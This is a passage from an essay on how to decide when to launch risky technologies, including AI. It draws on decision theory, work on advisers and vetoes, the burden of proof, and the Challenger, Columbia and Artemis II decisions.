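The model also assumes that the parties err independently. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of four parties have a correlation of 0.5, a launch worth −1 goes ahead 37% of the time instead of 50%. If they all make exactly the same error, a harmful launch is no more likely with four parties than with one.

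This weakens the curse, but it also weakens the remedies. With a correlation of 0.5, acting on the average estimate lets the bad launch through 10% of the time instead of 2%. A reader of the essay described a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement looks like overwhelming support but is only one opinion, and the dissenting 10% may have reached theirs separately. Adding a fifth AI company to a vote of four may therefore help less than adding one competent outsider who reasons differently.

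### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society often has the problem under control. An optimist's decision to go ahead does little harm if it only leads to further checks. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria, and a computer model flags possible side effects. The researcher should still send it on for further study, even though rival researchers might all have passed over it, because the later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Similarly, markets need entrepreneurs who believe in ideas that most people consider worthless.

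Armstrong expected the unilateralist's curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. In the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way to catch the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer's judgement was the last safeguard. Large technology companies are in a similar position when they can release a popular product to huge numbers of people before any regulator reacts. Armstrong thought future AI would combine all three conditions, though he excluded the AI of 2016.

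## When an advocate should defer to a cautious adviser

An advocate who suspects she is biased towards launching can try to correct her own judgement or let a more cautious person overrule her.

1. The advocate's estimate leans towards launch.
2. She cannot fully correct for this alone.
3. A wrong launch costs more than a wrong delay of similar size.
4. There is an adviser who is as well informed as she is and leans the other way.
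5. So she should let that adviser set the launch date, or at least block it.

The advocate can defer to different degrees. She might listen to the adviser and then decide for herself. She might promise not to launch without his consent, which gives him a veto. Or she might hand over the decision, so that he can also order a launch while she still hesitates.

### Are the premises true?

The evidence on conflicts of interest and motivated reasoning suggests that most advocates are biased towards launching. But this evidence is about averages, and a particular advocate may not have this bias or may already have overcorrected for it.

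It is difficult for an advocate to correct her own bias because people cannot measure their own biases. If she knew that she always overstated the chance of safety by 20 percentage points, she could subtract 20 and would not need an adviser. In practice, she has to guess the size of the correction using the same biased judgement.

Whether a wrong launch is worse than a wrong delay depends on the technology, as the timing examples showed. Where safety research achieves little, an advocate who defers to a cautious adviser could avoid a wrong launch but make a worse mistake by delaying.

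The right adviser may be hard to find. An insider sees the evidence but may need the advocate's goodwill, while an outsider is freer to object but knows less. Disagreement can partly make up for this. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models a decision-maker choosing among advisers who all want the same outcome but start from different beliefs. Advisers who disagree more with the decision-maker have more reason to look for evidence, though they also reveal less of what they find. In the model, the best choice is someone who disagrees at least a little.

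### Two advisers

Suppose that half of all systems are safe and that the advocate can consult a cautious adviser or an enthusiast.

| Adviser | Says go to safe systems | Says go to unsafe systems | Chance of safety after a go | Chance of safety after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 96% | 34% |
| Enthusiast | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |

Safe and unsafe systems are equally common, so the 96% is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.02). As in the earlier comparison of an advocate with a neutral expert, an answer is stronger evidence when it goes against the adviser's lean. The most informative answers here are therefore the cautious adviser's "go" and the enthusiast's "no".

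Which adviser can change the advocate's decision depends on how confident she needs to be that the technology is safe. If a wrong launch does harm L and a wrong delay does harm D, she should launch when the chance of safety is above L/(L + D). A required confidence of 95% means that a wrong launch is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay. Without advice, she is only 50% confident, so she should wait. The enthusiast's advice alone cannot raise her confidence to 95%, but a go from the cautious adviser raises it to 96%, so she can then launch.

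At a required confidence of 30%, a wrong delay is more than twice as bad as a wrong launch, and she should launch unless someone gives her good reason not to. If the cautious adviser says no, the chance of safety is still 34%, so she would launch anyway, but she would not launch if the enthusiast said no, because the chance would then be only 4%. Either adviser could change her decision if the required confidence is between 34% and 66%, and the cautious one is the better guide above 50%.

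The cautious adviser must also be good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. For his approval to raise the chance of safety from 50% to 95%, he must be at least 19 times as likely to approve a safe system as an unsafe one. Here he is 25 times as likely. If he approved 5% of unsafe systems instead of 2%, his approval would raise the chance of safety only to 91%, and no advice from him could justify a launch.

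### Why advocates prefer enthusiasts

In political science, *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) similarly showed that a rational decision-maker may do best to seek out biased advice, even when unbiased advice is just as easy to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a serious mistake.

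Calvert's result supports consulting a cautious adviser only if the advocate requires high confidence before launching. If she sets the threshold too low, say at 30%, she will find an enthusiastic adviser more informative, and by her own standard she will be right. So an advocate can surround herself with people who share her views even if she is intelligent, diligent and honest.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert with a model that shows how this happens. A project is worth *p* + *θ* to the decision-maker and *a* + *θ* to the adviser, where *p* is the decision-maker's lean towards the project and *a* is the adviser's. Only the adviser knows *θ*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −*t* to *t*. The adviser recommends the project if *a* + *θ* is positive. The most useful adviser has the same lean as the decision-maker (*a* =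 *p*). The decision-maker will ignore a no from any adviser whose lean is below 2*p* − *t*.

Let t be 1, and suppose that the advocate's lean is 0.4 and the public's is −0.3. An adviser who shared the public's view would say no whenever θ was below 0.3. If the advocate heard no, she would expect θ to be −0.35, halfway between −1 and 0.3. The launch would still be worth 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 to her, so she would go ahead. So the adviser who judges best for the public cannot change her mind by advice alone.

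People do not always choose advisers as the theory recommends. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that held more blue balls than red. Each could first consult a blue expert or a red one. Experts reported the ball's colour truthfully if they knew it and otherwise named their own colour. When both kinds of expert were equally likely to know the colour, participants correctly chose the blue expert in 66% to 70% of decisions. When 70% of the blue experts but only 30% of the red ones did not know the colour, participants chose the blue expert only 24% of the time.

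That was sensible when six of the ten balls were blue. But the participants did the same when eight were blue, even though blue would still have been more likely after a red expert reported "red". People seem willing to listen to a source that leans against their expectations if they can see that it is more reliable, sometimes even when it cannot help them. However, the participants had not spent years hoping for one outcome, as an advocate may have.

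### Advice, consent or handing over the decision

An adviser whom the advocate can overrule may be tempted to exaggerate. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. An adviser will not lie if the lie would push the decision further than he wants. If the decision is a number between 0 and 1, the better-informed adviser is honest when consulted alone as long as his ideal decision differs from the leader's by no more than 1/8. If the leader also consults a second, equally informed adviser, that limit falls to 1/10, because each report then moves the decision less and a lie is less likely to overshoot.

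A leader should consult both a loyal adviser and a better-informed one if the better-informed adviser's bias is small. If his bias is larger, she should drop the loyal adviser to keep him honest. She should dismiss him and bring the loyal adviser back only if his bias is too large for him to be honest. Migrow and colleagues give the example of President Obama, who promised to end the war in Iraq but kept his predecessor's defence secretary, Robert Gates, for his experience. An advocate should likewise prefer a knowledgeable critic to a loyal assistant, but a critic whose aims are very different from hers may not give her honest advice. A critic with a veto doesn't need to exaggerate the danger to stop the launch.

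In some cases, taking a cautious adviser's advice may work as well as letting him decide. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, consider a decision-maker who has to choose when to act and depends on a better-informed adviser. If the adviser prefers to act later than she does, he can wait until his own preferred date and then recommend acting. By then she wishes she had acted earlier, so she acts at once. The adviser therefore has no reason to mislead her, and handing him the decision would achieve nothing more. An adviser who prefers to act earlier, such as a product manager who wants an early launch in order to build an empire, is less credible because the decision-maker can respond to his recommendation by waiting longer.

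An advocate with a cautious adviser is better off than a board that relies on the developer's own managers to say when a product is ready, provided she actually waits for him to approve the launch. In the model, the decision-maker sets a limit on how long she will wait. If she is too eager to launch, she will set too short a limit, and only a veto would prevent that.

The next table compares consent with handing over the decision. It assumes that the advocate judges systems as the enthusiast does, that she and the adviser make independent mistakes, and that a wrong launch is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, which counts as 1.

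| Who decides | Safe systems launched | Unsafe systems launched | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate | 98% | 50% | 4.76 |
| The cautious adviser | 50% | 2% | 0.44 |
| Both must agree | 49% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Nobody ever launches | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Handing the decision to the adviser removes about nine-tenths of the loss. Requiring his consent is better still, because the advocate keeps her power to say no. She rarely uses it, but if she objects to a system that he has approved, the chance that it is safe falls from 96% back to 50%. When a wrong launch does this much harm, she should therefore let the adviser block a launch date but not set one. However, he rejects so many safe systems that following him is only slightly better than never launching anything.

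These figures assume that nobody changes their behaviour because of the veto. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that a boss who delegates to a better-informed subordinate usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless their interests conflict sharply. In reply, Marino (2007) shows in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that keeping the veto is better if it leads the subordinate to drop poor proposals, even when the conflict is small. Developers choose which systems to put forward, so Marino's case seems closer to a launch decision.

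### The conservative central banker

Economists have a well-known argument for putting someone unusually cautious in charge. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, the central bank can create jobs by letting prices rise faster than expected. But workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so society gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A central banker who hates inflation is less tempted to do this, so people expect less inflation. But this banker does too little to protect employment after a large shock to supply, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil.

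The best banker therefore places a large but finite weight on inflation. In a simple textbook version of the model, let society's weight be 1 and the banker's w, and set the temptation to inflate and the typical size of shocks to 1. The avoidable loss is

1/w² + (1 + w²)/(1 + w)²

where the first part comes from inflation that everyone expects and the second from shocks. A banker who shares society's preferences produces a loss of 1.50. The loss is smallest, at 0.73, when the banker's weight is about 3.2, and it rises towards 1.00 for one who cares only about inflation. If shocks are typically twice as large, the best weight falls to about 1.9.

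A cautious launch authority has similar advantages and drawbacks. A developer may sincerely promise to wait until a system is safe, then be tempted to break the promise once the system is finished and rivals are close. A cautious authority would be less easily tempted and would keep the promise. But the same authority might do great harm in an emergency, for example by demanding the usual evidence for a vaccine while an epidemic spreads.

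However, caution helps a central bank for a different reason than it helps a launch authority. Rogoff's society gains from a cautious banker even if its own judgement is perfect, because the banker's reputation changes what other people expect. Most of the danger from a launch does not depend on anyone's expectations. If a launch authority already has accurate beliefs and requires the right level of confidence, replacing it with a more cautious one usually just causes mistaken delays. A cautious launch authority is valuable mainly because it corrects someone else's bias or resists a temptation. Central banks also make the same kind of decision many times a year, so the public can see how a banker performs. Nobody can learn much about a launch authority from a single decision, particularly if it was to wait.

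### When equally good judges disagree

An advocate can obey a veto and still think it mistaken, as in the moral deference that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask whether she should also change her mind. A peer is someone you consider as likely as you are to be right if the two of you disagree.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend judge many horse races without ever learning which horse won. If you could be 70% sure of being right each time you disagreed, you would count most of the disagreements as your friend's mistakes and eventually become confident that you were the better judge, which Elga considers absurd.

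The simplest way to give both estimates equal weight is to average them. If the advocate puts the chance of safety at 98% and the adviser at 80%, both should move to 89%. If launching requires 95% confidence, the advocate should then wait, even if she has the final say.

Under Elga's full view, which covers more than averaging, you should ask how likely you thought you were to be right before you worked through the question, given what you now know about the circumstances. If your friend cannot think straight in hot weather and the day turns out hot, you can give your own judgment more weight. A financial stake or a long public commitment affects an advocate's judgment as heat affects that friend's. If she would expect other people in her position to misjudge, she should expect the same of herself, and treat an equally informed adviser without such a stake as more likely to be right than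 she is.

Christensen similarly argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) that disagreement among competent people often requires them to be much less confident. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011), he adds that you should assess the other person without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed matter. The advocate therefore cannot dismiss the adviser for reaching what the advocate thinks is the wrong answer about the launch.

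Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. The same evidence may reasonably support slightly different levels of confidence, and then neither person has to change theirs. Kelly also thinks the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on who believes what. If two people have both misread the evidence, splitting the difference does not make their opinions reasonable, and someone who has read it correctly may be entitled to keep their opinion.

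That seems plausible as an account of rationality, but it is little help to the advocate. If she has misread the evidence, she will still think she has read it correctly. And if 93% and 97% are both reasonable levels of confidence when launching requires 95%, someone still has to decide whether to launch.

A more serious difficulty is that advocates and critics seldom regard each other as peers. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have already disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it. Similarly, an advocate may think the adviser was wrong about earlier systems, the pace of research and the benefits of the technology. On Elga's view, she can then discount his opinion, and his opposition could even be a reason for her to be more confident.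 She can partly avoid this problem by judging him only on questions that events have since settled, such as which past systems failed.

### An adviser who never says yes

Giving a veto to an adviser who would reject every system amounts to a ban. The cautious adviser in the example approves 26% of all systems, so he would refuse ten in a row only about 5% of the time. After ten refusals, the advocate could reasonably suspect that her adviser would reject every system, though her systems may also be worse than she thinks.

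A technology that people launch only once gives the advocate no such record. She could show the adviser the files on older systems, with the outcomes removed, and see whether he approves any that turned out to be safe. It would also help to agree on a date after which someone else reviews his veto. As in Grenadier and colleagues' model, the best arrangement is to wait for an adviser who prefers a later launch, but not indefinitely.

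### An advocate who picks the adviser

If the advocate can choose the adviser, she may choose one who will agree with her. In Letterie and Swank's basic model, the best adviser for informing her is one who shares her lean exactly. The power to dismiss an adviser has much the same effect, because an adviser who knows his predecessor was dismissed for disagreeing has a reason to agree.

An extension of the model, in which the decision-maker needs approval from a parliament more sceptical than she is, suggests a partial remedy. If parliament is only mildly sceptical, a recommendation from her ally is enough to persuade it. If it is more sceptical, she does better to choose an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, even though he is less useful to her privately. So the people whose approval she needs can improve her choice of adviser by being harder to convince. A more direct solution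 is for somebody else to appoint the adviser, preferably before anyone has seen the safety results.

### Status quo bias

Cautious people may prefer waiting simply because it leaves things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58% wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred the more reliable one.

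The reversal test is meant to detect this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity should explain why the present level is the best one, since few of the possible levels can be. An adviser who insists on two large trials of a medicine, for example, should be able to say why one would be too few and three too many. An advocate who rejects any change to a planned launch date also needs a reason why that date is better than a month earlier or later.

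An adviser can pass the test by pointing out that a launch is hard to undo and that researchers are still learning. Bostrom and Ord reply to such arguments that uncertainty can hide unexpected benefits as well as dangers, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected benefits. That is correct, but waiting can show which is greater, and it usually leaves the option to launch later.

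They also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply dulls everyone's mind, and people take a permanent treatment to make up for it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, so it is hard to see why the treatment would have been bad without the poison. One could similarly ask the adviser whether he would keep a medicine that had been in use for years. He could say yes and still oppose a new one, because years of use would have shown that the old one was safe. The test works better for the paper's example, which assumes from the start that the treatment is medically safe.

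### Who is responsible

Another objection is that deference lets both the advocate and the adviser avoid responsibility. The advocate can say the adviser approved the launch, and the adviser can say he only gave advice. This worry is old. Migrow and colleagues quote the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that rulers wanted to use experts' knowledge "without having to abdicate in their favor."

Requiring the adviser's consent to a launch keeps both people responsible for the decision better than the alternatives do. The adviser cannot claim that he only gave advice, because the launch needed his agreement. The advocate is still responsible too, because she has to conclude that the system is ready before she asks him.

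If the advocate becomes careless about what she submits because she expects the adviser to catch her mistakes, his approval becomes less reliable. When half of the systems she submits are safe, a system he approves has a 96% chance of being safe. If only one in five is safe, that chance falls to 86% even if his judgment is just as good, which is too low if the required confidence is 95%. She therefore remains responsible for what she submits and for telling him everything she knows about it.

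## The burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive

The cautious adviser in the last section always answered yes or no, but an honest adviser will often have to answer that the evidence does not settle the question. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must show what. Inconclusive evidence leads to a launch if the rule is "launch unless someone shows it is unsafe", and to a delay if the rule is "hold unless someone shows it is safe".

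Evidence before a first launch is rarely decisive, because nobody has seen the technology in full use. Even a good record leaves considerable uncertainty. A rocket with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely about one time in twenty. Whoever decides whether the default is to launch or to wait therefore often determines the launch date.

### Two defaults

Suppose developers propose 100 systems, 80 of them safe and 20 dangerous. Tests correctly identify 30% of each kind and give no information about the rest.

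| Rule | Safe systems launched | Dangerous systems launched |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unless shown unsafe | 80 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Hold unless shown safe | 24 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

The second rule prevents 14 wrong launches but causes 56 wrong delays, so it is the better rule if a wrong launch is more than four times as bad as a wrong delay. Better tests would reduce both numbers but leave the ratio at four to one, which is the ratio of safe systems to dangerous ones. The right default therefore depends on how common dangerous systems are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

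The default also affects how hard developers look for faults. A developer who may launch unless someone finds a fault has little reason to search for one, while a developer who has to wait for evidence of safety has a reason to pay for the tests, and usually has the data and staff to run them. But requiring such evidence lets whoever judges it always ask for more, so the rule has to state how much confidence is enough.

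### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to set a default for new dangers, but its versions differ widely. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't specify how much precaution to take or who has to prove what.

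The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that nobody can consistently follow the strong version of the precautionary principle. It forbids any option that might cause harm, and because delay can also kill people, it forbids launching, waiting and regulating alike. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers and tend to fear a new loss more than they miss a benefit they never had.

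That objection seems right about the principle as a complete guide to action. It is less damaging to a default for a particular kind of decision, where someone has already compared the two harms. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe. But anyone who proposes "hold unless shown safe" should be able to say how long the hold might last and who would suffer from it. In January 1986, the people arguing about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger had very different ideas about that.

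### The Challenger teleconference

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, reconstructs what happened the day before the launch, largely from the participants' testimony.

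On 27 January NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds and asked everyone involved whether they could try again the next morning, and nobody mentioned the boosters. Thiokol's seal engineers learned only afterwards that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. One Marshall manager understood this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into.

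The second call began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that the cold would harden the rubber and make it seal more slowly, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". On the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past the first ring and left jet-black grease around almost a third of the circumference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings any colder than that.

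Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much less had escaped then, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data to do it.

Before the Challenger launch, the engineers discussed the flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, data that had been available before the launch. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged seals, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the investigators knew what they were looking for. The full data included no flight below 53°F, so they could not have proved what would happen near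 freezing, but they would have made a launch much harder to defend.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the second ring would hold if the first was slow to seal. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. By his own account, he may have said that the limit could keep the shuttle on the ground until April. That overstated the likely delay, since two days earlier the forecast had been for temperatures in the mid-sixties.

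Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, said a management decision was necessary and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. the company rejoined the call, said the data were inconclusive and recommended a launch.

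### How the burden moved

The managers had recalled one reassuring set of tests, in which damaged rings still sealed, but those tests were not done in the cold. Otherwise they had the same evidence that had led Lund, a couple of hours earlier, to recommend waiting. But the question had changed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Rogers Commission. In all his earlier dealings with Marshall, Thiokol had had to prove that it was ready. He said he should have noticed the switch but did not. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

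Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers could not have proved the seals would fail. *Challenger*'s boosters had six such joints and five of them held, so anyone who claimed to have proved that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about five of the six. The engineers could show that a launch would take the joints outside all previous experience. Under the usual rule, which required proof that a launch was safe, that was reason enough to wait. It did not count as a reason once the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

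*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to a joint in the right booster and called the decision to launch flawed. A formal launch constraint had been in place because of the O-rings since July 1985, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two officials above Marshall in the launch chain, did not know about the waivers or the argument with Thiokol. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late the night before the launch about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the seals. He thought officials at his level had resolved the matter.

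The Rogers Commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the commission that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and directed Thiokol to reassess it.

### A gamble or a habit

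In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that nobody at Marshall or Thiokol broke the rules that night or believed they were taking an unusual risk. At first she had held something like the view many people reached, that managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep a schedule and a contract. When the rings first showed damage in 1981, engineers analysed it and found a margin of safety. The next damage was a little worse, and they found a margin again. Over several years, a defect that the design did not allow for became an expected condition of flight. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

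The testimony supports much of this account. Aldrich found that Marshall had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it and report it upwards. Boisjoly's main chart had come from an earlier presentation on why it was acceptable to keep flying. The engineers who opposed the launch on 27 January had helped make the case for flying that their managers were now using against them.

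Vaughan's account is weaker on the last few hours. A manager who hears his own engineers recommend a delay, and then asks their vice president to think like a manager, knows he is setting aside a warning. Probably nobody on the call thought the boosters would fail, but several people knew the specialists opposed launching and chose not to tell the officials who would give the final approval.

The two views point to different remedies. If managers gamble because of their interests, someone without those interests should decide. If a whole organisation has come to accept a danger step by step, a new manager promoted from within will inherit its idea of what is normal, even if he is honest and has little to gain. The decider would then have to be someone who took no part in the earlier steps and would have found six waivers in a row odd, or at least someone who has to approve each exception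 separately and can see how many there have been.

### Engineers with their own line of command

NASA replaced managers and redesigned the joint after 1986. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but mission managers turned them down. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing seven more people. The official investigators, whose staff included Vaughan, noted that engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe.

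The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, but not for cost or schedule. NASA headquarters would fund it. NASA introduced a version of this and later settled on a lighter one. Engineering, safety and medical officers attached to each programme now report to their own superiors instead of the programme manager. A manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs their agreement, and either side can appeal a dispute through its own chain of command, up to NASA's administrator.

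Technical authority would have helped in 1986, when Mulloy could waive the constraint on his own boosters, but its limits became clear in 2006. Before the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because more delay would put later flights under greater time pressure. They did not appeal, since the crew could have waited aboard the International Space Station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. Technical authority had made sure that their dissent reached Griffin and that he answered for overriding it, but it had not given them a veto.

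### Artemis II

In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission sent four astronauts around the Moon in the Orion capsule. Artemis I, a flight without a crew in 2022, had come back with pieces missing from its heat shield. *Artemis II's last test*, in National Geographic, explains that the shield's material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it during re-entry, cracked it and blew charred chunks away.

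The new capsule already had a nearly identical shield, and NASA (2024) announced that it would fly the capsule anyway. According to *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), NASA decided against fitting a more porous shield and chose a steeper return, so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that caused the damage. The steeper path cut the distance the capsule could travel after entering the atmosphere by more than 60%, which left fewer ways to avoid bad weather at the landing site. This is a small example of Sunstein's point, since the precaution against one danger made another slightly worse.

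Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025 and reopened the question. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that he declared "full confidence" in the shield after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former director of NASA's mission operations, had already studied the problem. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that Hill's experts needed weeks to understand it fully, even with help from NASA's engineers. The half-day review could show whether the critics' questions had answers, but it left little time to check whether those answers were correct.

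The most persistent critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had been a NASA research scientist for two decades. He told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen. Isaacman invited him and reporters to the January review. The Planetary Society writes that the two former astronauts who attended with concerns appeared to accept the decision afterwards, but Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* that Camarda renewed his objections after attending.

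The critics had serious technical objections. The Idle Words blog essay *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly* objected that NASA's new analysis relied on the same models that had failed to predict the damage. Ed Pope, another critic, complained to Scientific American that the agency had neither changed the material nor retested it on an uncrewed flight.

NASA accepted more of the burden of proof than it had in 1986. It found a cause, reproduced the damage on the ground and asked what would happen if its explanation was wrong. In one test, described by the space blog jatan.space, engineers heated the structure beneath the shield for up to ten minutes to simulate the loss of large pieces of the shield, and found that the capsule should stay intact. The *Challenger* engineers never had time to collect this kind of evidence. But NASA also judged whether its own evidence was good enough, and nobody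 outside the agency had to agree. Camarda got a hearing but had no power to stop the flight.

### What a safe return proves

The capsule splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports that NASA's detailed analysis in October found nine damaged areas on the shield, compared with 103 after Artemis I.

The crew's survival alone is weak evidence of who was right. Before the flight, Pope had told Scientific American that it would probably succeed, because he did not put the risk above 50%. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of losing the crew at 1%, a critic puts it at 10%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. A safe return has a 99% chance on the optimist's estimate and a 90% chance on the critic's, so one safe return should raise the observer's confidence in the optimist from 50% to only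 52%. Ten safe returns would raise it to about 72%.

The count of damaged areas is much better evidence. NASA's explanation implied that a steeper return would greatly reduce the damage, and it did. According to NASA (2026), the shield also behaved as it had in the ground tests. These results are good reason to trust the explanation, and so to think that the risk was lower than the critics feared. Before *Challenger*, managers had seen 24 safe flights, but the condition of the seals on those flights was a warning. An organisation that looks only at whether crews came home will miss both the reassuring evidence and the warnings.

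Even so, the decision could have been wrong. That depends on what NASA knew in January, and on whether the time saved by forgoing a new shield or another uncrewed flight was worth the extra risk. A risk smaller than the critics feared may still have been too large if it was easy to avoid. Judging people by outcomes also gives them bad incentives. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

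### A call that anyone can use

The wording of the question put to a group before a launch affects who bears the burden of proof, because it determines how silence is counted. At the end of the *Challenger* teleconference, a manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. He took this as agreement, but Boisjoly thought he had already done all he could. In a launch poll, a "no-go" from any station stops the rocket, and so does silence, because every station has to say "go" aloud.

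A launch poll can miss a risk if it leaves out the people who understand it. On 27 January, NASA polled everyone on its list about the new launch time, but the engineers who understood the seals were in Utah and had not yet seen the forecast. McDonald was at the launch site and argued for delay until nearly midnight. The managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his objections as advice.

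Written limits make a hold easier to call. The crosswinds that stopped the launch on the 27th exceeded a written limit, and nobody had to prove that they would cause a crash. The joints had no written temperature limit. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that if he had known about the 53°F recommendation, he would not have launched at a lower temperature.

People have to be able to call a hold without being punished for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without punishment. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified about the teleconference, and reinstated him only under pressure from Congress. His demotion would not have made it easier for others to speak up. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want organisations to report whether anyone has ever used or tested a power to stop, since an untried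 power may not work.

Finally, a hold has to do little harm. If each of 20 stations has a 1% chance of calling an unnecessary hold, about 18% of countdowns will stop for no good reason. This is the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most worried person decides, but the team loses little if it can try again the next day.

A go/no-go poll works best for problems that a short delay can resolve, such as a wrong gauge reading or bad weather. Mission managers were unanimous on the day Artemis II launched, but by then the heat shield had been on the capsule for years, and replacing it would have meant a long delay. Postponing the launch by an afternoon could not have settled doubts about the heat shield.

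## Separating the promoter from the gatekeeper

NASA needed no outside approval to fly Artemis II with a heat shield that critics doubted. A drug company, by contrast, needs approval from a gatekeeper that is meant to have no stake in the launch. The protection this gives depends on how separate the gatekeeper really is and what it can do when it disagrees.

### Three kinds of independence

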